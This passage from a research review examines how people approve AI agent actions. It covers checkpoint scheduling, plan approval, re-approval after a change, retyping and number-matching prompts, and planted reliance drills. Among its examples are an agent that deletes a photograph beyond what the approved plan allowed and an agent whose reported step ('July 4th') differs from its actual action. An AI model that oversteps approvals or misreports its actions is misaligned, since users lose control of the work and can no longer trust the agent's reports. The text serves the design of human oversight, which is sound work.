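Judging first may have made a radiologist's agreement slightly more informative, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists who judged first also seem to have stuck to their own first answer instead of the AI's. Judging first did not take longer on average, as both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, although times varied widely between radiologists. Those who judged first also found the AI less useful, which could make the arrangement unpopular.

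The effect of order was larger in an experiment on shopping. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants then saw an AI-written summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, in one order or the other. The researchers edited the summaries to make them clearly positive or negative, and asked participants to rate the product on a five-point scale after each stage.

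In the researchers' model, a summary that came first moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points in its direction, compared with 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. The reviews' influence did not depend on whether they came before or after the summary. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews, so reading them could correct a first impression from the summary.

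People did not always notice the summary's influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but in about 28% of cases it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had. A user who says "I ignore the agent's description and look at the command" might also be wrong about what influenced them.

The experiment can't show which order leads to better decisions, because there was no correct rating. It also used reviews that any shopper could understand, whereas Claude Code's dialog shows the short description "Run the test suite" beside a command that may be hard to read. Someone who can't understand the command can't use it to correct a misleading description, so putting the command first would probably help experts more than beginners.

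### Confirming during a task or at the end

An agent working through a long task can ask for confirmation after every step, at a few points, or only when it has finished. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) began with observations of eight people supervising commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if something seemed wrong, searched the record for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end.

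The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to save the user's time. In simplified form, the expected cost of working until the next check and dealing with what it reveals is:

time to confirm + sum over the steps of [chance that the first error is at that step × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work from there)]

Each check takes time, but a longer gap between checks leaves more steps to search and redo after an error. The paper describes a five-step task in which the agent's chances of getting each step right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. The agent completes all five correctly only 32% of the time, so a user who checks only at the end will find a failure about two times in three. The model can place checks closer together where errors are likely or hard to repair.

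In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Each person tried both schedules, in a balanced order, so differences between people can't explain the result.

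The time saved comes from finding errors earlier, and the model assumes that users recognise an error when a check reaches it. In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. Missing an error could have worse consequences with intermediate checks, because in the model, once a user confirms a step, everything before it counts as correct and later searches cover only the steps that follow. A user who confirms too hastily halfway through a task could therefore search the wrong steps when the final result turns out to be faulty.

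What the user sees at each check also matters. The most common error in the preliminary study was a mismatch between the agent's reported and actual actions. For example, one agent planning a trip listed the step "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed that it had selected July 9th. A user who confirmed the list of steps would have approved the wrong date, however often the agent asked.

The schedule also suits only work that an agent can redo. It measures an error by the time needed to redo the work, so a misplaced item in a shopping cart would count much the same as an email to the wrong person if both took equally long to repeat. For irreversible actions, the check has to come before the action, even if a later check would be more efficient.

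### Approving a plan before the work begins

Plan approval moves the person's decision to the start, when changing course is easiest. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this arrangement with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including flight booking and credit card payments. In a simulated environment, an agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out one action at a time. The study examined how users' involvement in each stage affected their trust and the quality of the results.

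Involvement helped when users repaired a flawed plan or corrected an error during execution, but it did not make their trust match the quality of the outcome. The researchers suggest that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. In the Microsoft experiments on finished work, people similarly accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

In some tasks, users' involvement made the plan worse, so an edited plan isn't necessarily better than the original. Involvement also took considerable mental effort and lowered users' confidence in their decisions. Lower confidence might help if it made users doubt incorrect results, but their failure to match trust to outcomes suggests that it didn't do this reliably.

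The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans therefore doesn't show that the revised plans were better or that users could tell which accepted plans would fail.

He et al. recommend adapting the level of user involvement to the task and the person rather than fixing it. Some checks during execution would still be needed to catch errors too detailed to appear in a plan, such as a wrong date on a booking page.

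### Approving again after a change

A user approves a plan before the agent has discovered everything it needs to know, so the agent may have to depart from the plan. Suppose a user approves a plan to delete three duplicate photographs. While carrying it out, the agent finds a fourth it also considers a duplicate, and deletes all four. The log would contain an approved plan followed by a deletion, but the user never agreed to delete the fourth.

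An observer also learns nothing from the approval about whether deleting the fourth photograph was acceptable. The user clicked before the agent proposed that deletion, so the click was equally likely whether the photograph was a worthless copy or the only picture of a relative. The approval's likelihood ratio for the added deletion is therefore 1, however carefully the user read the original plan. The ratio can rise only if the user makes a new decision after seeing the change.

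An action can also change while its text stays the same, as when an agent edits the `setup.py` script after the developer has approved running it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because something changes between when a program checks it and when the program uses it. The harness can guard against this by storing a digital fingerprint of the script when the developer approves it and requesting approval again if the fingerprint no longer matches. This doesn't work for everything, such as a price on a website that may change between approval and purchase. In that case, the user would need to approve a maximum price instead.

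When a user corrects an error in Zhou and colleagues' system, the steps before the error stay confirmed. The remaining steps become a new task, for which the model recalculates when to check. The researchers designed this to save time, but the same division would work for permission. Earlier approvals could stand for completed steps, while the user decides again about any later step that has changed.

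Asking again after every small change would produce many more prompts, and people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. To limit prompts about messages, Yan suggests that when a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. A harness could similarly ask again when an action's recipient, amount of money or affected files change, but not when only a spelling mistake is corrected.

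To reliably detect when the user needs to decide again, the harness has to compare more than the details on the screen. In the invoice example, the user wanted the auditor to receive only summary totals. If the agent replaced the totals in an approved `report.csv` with the raw invoice rows, the recipient and filename would stay the same, so the harness would have to check the file's contents to detect the change.

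## Confirmation steps that ask for more than a click

Asking again after a change achieves little if the person answers by reflex. Some confirmation steps therefore require the person to enter something before approving, such as a name, a number or the answer to a question. A correct response is better evidence of understanding than a click, but how much better depends on what the person needs to know to give it.

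### Forcing a look at the decisive detail

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, hired people online to review three games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which showed a fake Windows dialog offering to install Silverlight, a Microsoft browser add-on. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. In all, 2,277 people saw one dialog each.

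Several versions of the dialog added a step when the mouse reached the "install" option. One opened a small pop-up with instructions to look at the publisher and click OK. Another spread a yellow highlight across the publisher's name and kept "install" disabled for five seconds. Others required the person to swipe the mouse across the name or to retype it, with pasting disabled. People could always cancel without doing any of this.

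| Dialog | Installed from real publisher | Installed from fake publisher | Likelihood ratio of an installation | Fake-publisher installers who could not identify the name afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 1.0 | 44 of 53 |
| Pop-up with an OK button | 68% | 55% | 1.2 | 45 of 53 |
| Swipe across the name | 56% | 36% | 1.5 | 22 of 31 |
| Highlight and delay | 60% | 31% | 1.9 | 14 of 30 |
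| Retype the name | 60% | 32% | 1.8 | 8 of 31 |

With the plain dialog, people were almost as likely to install from the fake publisher as from the real one. The pop-up helped only a little, so a second click is a poor substitute for making people deal with the detail they need to check. Retyping and the delay each halved installations from the fake publisher and hardly affected installations from the real one. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the improvement from swiping alone was not.

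The last column shows that 23 of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed anyway later picked it out of a list, so they had taken in the decisive detail and still gone ahead. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The other eight of the 31 had copied the misspelling letter by letter but couldn't identify it a few minutes later, so retyping the name didn't show that they had taken it in.

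Making people wait longer did not help them choose better. In a second experiment, a game requested permission either to store a website cookie or to read every file on the computer. With a five-second delay, people granted 36% of the harmless requests and 27% of the dangerous ones. With a ten-second delay, they granted 24% and 19%. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so these percentages are rough, but the extra five seconds seem to have made people give up on both kinds of request.

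Retyping also made people in this experiment less likely to approve harmless requests. They granted 7 of 30, compared with 47 of 82 with the plain dialog. A designer who looked only at the dangerous requests, where retyping cut approvals to 2 of 28, would miss this effect.

### Noticing a change after many repetitions

Those participants each saw a single dialog, so the researchers ran a third experiment to test repetition. People dismissed as many dialogs as they could in five minutes by clicking "yes". Halfway through, a status line that had only counted the dialogs changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. Of those with the plain dialog, 14% obeyed the first time, compared with 73% of those who had to retype the line.

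This comparison could not show whether retyping prevented habituation or simply worked better from the start. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), repeated the experiment with groups who saw the instruction after only a few dialogs. Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, his doctoral thesis, gives detailed counts for an experiment of the same design with 2,567 people:

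| Dialog | Obeyed after 1 dialog | After 20 dialogs | After 150 seconds of dialogs | Median time per dialog after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 21% | 7% | 1.2 s |
| Highlight and delay | 83% | 60% | 44% | 6.8 s |
| Swipe across the line | 58% | 55% | 59% | 3.9 s |
| Retype the line | 71% | 87% | 87% | 12.9 s |

The delay worked best at first, but its effect faded, presumably because people learned to wait without reading. Swiping and retyping remained effective because each new dialog required people to act on the line again. A yellow background that required no action was no better than the plain dialog after 20 repetitions.

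Swiping held up under repetition, but after 20 dialogs, people who swiped were still slightly less likely to notice the instruction than people who waited out a delay. Swiping did better only in the 150-second groups, where participants had typically seen 50 dialogs with the delay and about 77 with the swipe.

Bravo-Lillo suggests that the rise for retyping occurred because people grew tired of typing and so had more reason to accept an early finish. The rise doesn't mean that they became more attentive. In real work, the same boredom might lead them to switch the prompts off. At 12.9 seconds each, fifty prompts in a session would take about 11 minutes, compared with one minute for the plain dialog.

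The decisive information in the experiments was also easy to use, because it was always in one known place and the instruction was a plain sentence. But the designer of an agent's permission prompt has to choose which detail to emphasise before knowing where the danger is. Retyping `setup.py` would draw a developer's attention to the filename, which is the same whether the script is harmless or steals a key.

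### Sign-in approvals and matched numbers

Many organisations protect accounts with a push approval. After someone enters the password, the account owner's phone displays a request, and the owner presses "approve". *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how an attacker with a stolen password can exploit this by entering it repeatedly, which can send hundreds of requests to the owner's phone. The owner may press "approve" by accident, to stop the notifications, or because they assume one of the requests is their own.

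In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Weinert (2022) says that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with the passwords of 1,000 employees could expect to get into about 10 accounts by sending one request to each employee. If every request to the same person had an independent 1% chance of approval, an attacker who sent 100 would get at least one approved 63% of the time. Real requests aren't independent, since the account owner may become more annoyed or more suspicious as they arrive.

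With number matching, the sign-in screen displays a number that the owner must type into the app on their phone. An owner who didn't start the sign-in can't see the attacker's screen, so they can no longer let the attacker in by pressing "approve" out of annoyance. Each attempt produces a new number, so sending more requests doesn't help the attacker either.

The source of the number matters. Weinert counts "enter your PIN to approve" as a simple approval, although it takes more effort than a click, because people can enter a PIN without knowing anything about the sign-in they are approving. Passwords have a similar weakness, since people can enter the correct one without knowing who is asking for it. In another experiment in Bravo-Lillo's thesis, 199 people saw a fake Windows dialog that asked for their computer password, and 41 of them later said they had typed the real one.

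CISA recommends number matching only as an interim measure, for organisations that can't yet adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing. A second CISA fact sheet rates number matching as resistant to repeated push requests but still vulnerable to phishing. For example, a fake sign-in page could pass the victim's password to the real site and display the number the real site returns. The victim would then type the correct number and let the attacker in.

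The main argument for number matching is its mechanism, which should block an attacker who has only the password, unless the account owner guesses the number or gets it from somebody else. CISA's fact sheet on the method gives no figures for how many fraudulent sign-ins it prevents. Dark Reading reports that Microsoft counted 382,000 attacks of this kind in a year, but that figure measures attempts, not how many of them number matching stopped.

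A matched number therefore ties the person to a particular session, but it doesn't show that they know what the session will be able to do. A harness could display a code beside each proposed command and require the developer to type it on their phone, which would stop another program on the computer from approving the command by itself. But the developer could copy the code without reading the command, so the likelihood ratio for proposals from their own agent might not improve.

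When a phone's owner refuses a request they didn't start, it suggests that their password has leaked, because the phone displays a request only after someone has entered the right password. CISA therefore advises organisations to investigate every refusal.

### Typing the name of the item to be deleted

Some services require people to type the name of a project or database before they delete it, much as Guild Wars does with characters. This can catch the mistake of having the wrong item open. A developer who means to delete `shop-test` may notice that they are typing `shop-live` and stop.

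Requiring someone to type an item's name before deleting it can't catch a mistaken belief about the item. Someone who thinks `shop-live` is an abandoned copy will type the name correctly and delete a working database. The name also doesn't show what the database contains, what depends on it or whether a backup exists.

Aza Raskin objected that people concentrate on the typing and forget to reconsider the deletion. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments on software installation count against a strong version of this objection, because people who had to retype the publisher's name installed less from the fake publisher. But the fake publisher's name itself contained the warning sign. When someone deletes a database, the wrong database's name is also spelled correctly, so they have to compare it with the one they meant to delete. The experiments did not test that comparison.

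The typed text also has to vary. In the repetition experiments, the status line changed with every dialog, so people couldn't type it from memory. A step that always requires the word "delete" lacks this protection, because people could learn to type it out of habit. A step also lacks it if the agent or the clipboard can fill in the name.

### Comprehension questions before approval

A prompt could instead ask a question about the action, such as "Which folder will this command empty?", and accept an approval only after a correct answer. The installation experiment gives some idea of the effect. With the plain dialog, 44 of the 53 people who installed from the fake publisher could not identify its name afterwards. A question about the publisher would have made most of them look again. The other nine could have answered correctly and installed anyway, as could 23 of the 31 people who had retyped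 the name.

Guessing also weakens the evidence. Suppose 60% of people understand an action and the rest guess. If the question has two possible answers, 80% will pass, and a quarter of those who pass will have guessed. With four answers, 70% will pass, and one in seven of them will have guessed. Asking people to answer in their own words would reduce guessing, but a person or a program would have to mark the answers.

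Finding the right answer is harder still. For `python3 setup.py`, the harness would have to determine what the script does before it could generate a fair question. If it took the answer from the agent's description, people could pass by reading that description, even if it was false. Consequence statements built from a record of the agent's actions would be safer, but only for effects the record can show.

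The timing of the question also matters. The students in the app-store experiment had passed a quiz on dangerous permissions, yet still came to approve more risky apps. Unlike a quiz during training, a question at each prompt tests whether people are applying what they know to the action in front of them. Repeating the same question would probably make it a weaker test. If the answer to "Does this send data outside the company?" is "no" 99 times in 100, people may start answering "no" without looking.

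### Predicting the result

Asking a person to predict an action's effects comes closer to the definition of comprehension than most questions do. The person states what the action will change before it runs, and the harness compares that statement with what happens. For file changes, a holding area like the one in YoloFS would let the harness make the comparison before anything became permanent. An email would need a preview, because otherwise the harness could check the prediction only after sending the message.

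A correct prediction is stronger evidence that a person understands a command when it would have been hard to guess. Someone who predicts "The tests will run" for `npm test` will probably be right even if they haven't read the command. "It will delete three photographs and leave the album file alone" is much harder to get right by luck. A harness could score predictions by how much more accurate they are than a guess based on the usual outcome for that type of command.

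A correct prediction can still leave out the harmful part. A developer might predict that `setup.py` will install the project, but not that it will also send a private key to a stranger. The harness would have to detect the transfer and count it as a missed effect. People can also correctly predict an effect that they didn't ask for.

Making a prediction could also bias people. Someone who has just made a confident prediction might explain away a preview that contradicts it, like the radiologists who judged first and then kept their own answers. The radiology experiment didn't test this, because the radiologists weren't predicting what an action would do.

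### Planted tests in live work

Each step so far produces evidence about a single approval, whereas planted tests measure the share of harmful proposals that a person refuses. One model is threat image projection, which is used in airport security. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener that the weapon wasn't real.

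Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose something similar for people who use AI advice. They base the idea partly on phishing simulations, in which companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. An organisation running a reliance drill would:

1. choose a mistake to add to the AI's output
2. assess the risk of somebody acting on it
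3. run the drill
4. check for harm afterwards
5. help people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning

In Hunter and colleagues' main example, doctors use an AI system to draft replies to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error, and the email system blocks the message if the doctor tries to send it. Hunter and colleagues also outline a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students, but they report no results, so they haven't yet shown that such drills make people more careful.

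They define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A failed drill doesn't establish over-reliance, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without the AI. It does show that the doctor would have sent a harmful email, which is often more useful to know.

For software agents, the harness could display dangerous commands that it will never run, as in Anthropic's tester experiment. Repeating this for months could show whether a developer's refusal rate was falling, and comparing colleagues could show whether all the refusals came from a few of them.

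Estimating a developer's refusal rate precisely takes many planted commands. If a developer refuses 9 of 12, the 95% confidence interval for their true refusal rate runs from about 43% to 95%. If they refuse 38 of 50, it narrows to about 62% to 87%. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, one in 100 of them planted, would need 100 working days to see 50 planted commands. A team of 20 would see that many in a week, but the result would only describe the team as a whole.

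The approval rate for planted harmful proposals, combined with ordinary logs, gives a rough likelihood ratio. If a developer approves 97% of real proposals and 25% of planted ones, and nearly all the real ones are harmless, the developer is about 3.9 times as likely to approve a harmless proposal as a planted harmful one. The ratio applies only to the kinds of harm that were planted. A developer might refuse every planted command that wipes a disk and still approve a harmful `npm run analyze`.

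The tests also change the work they measure. Each one interrupts a developer, who then has to deal with the real command. More frequent harmful proposals may also make people more inclined to refuse any proposal. If a developer's refusal rate for harmless proposals rose from 3% to 10%, the developer would needlessly refuse 70 more of every 1,000 harmless proposals.

Hunter and colleagues also worry about morale, since employees may feel that their employer could trick them at any moment. People might also come to distrust good advice, or turn to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. A developer who suspects that an agent's proposed command is a test might approve it, assuming it is harmless, when the command is real. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the drills' purpose to staff after each one. For work where a false output is always too dangerous, such as nuclear command,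 they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

### The steps compared

The percentages in the last column come from Bravo-Lillo's repetition experiment. The entries for PINs, questions and predictions are inferences from the wider research on habit and rare targets.

| What the person does | What a correct response establishes | What it leaves open | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
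| Clicks OK on a second pop-up | They dismissed the pop-up | Whether they looked at the detail | Little effect even on first use |
| Waits while a detail is highlighted | The detail was on the screen for a few seconds | Whether they read it | Noticing fell from 83% to 44% |
| Swipes across a detail | They found where it was | Whether they took it in | Noticing stayed between 54% and 59% |
| Retypes a detail or an item's name | They copied the text correctly | What the text means, and whether the action is wanted | Noticing rose from 71% to 87%, at about 13 seconds a time |
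| Enters a PIN or password | They know it | Who is asking, and for what | Probably becomes automatic, because the entry never changes |
| Copies a number from the sign-in screen | They can see that session, or somebody gave them the number | Whether they understand what they are allowing | A new number each time prevents approval from memory |
| Answers a question about the action | They knew the answer or guessed it | Anything the question didn't cover | Probably weakens if the answer is nearly always the same |
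| Predicts the result | They expected the effects they named | Effects they didn't name, and whether they wanted any of them | Probably weakens if a stock prediction usually comes true |
| Refuses planted actions during normal work | Over many tests, how often they refuse that kind of harm | Whether they understood any particular action they approved | The estimate becomes more precise, but people may learn to recognise the tests |
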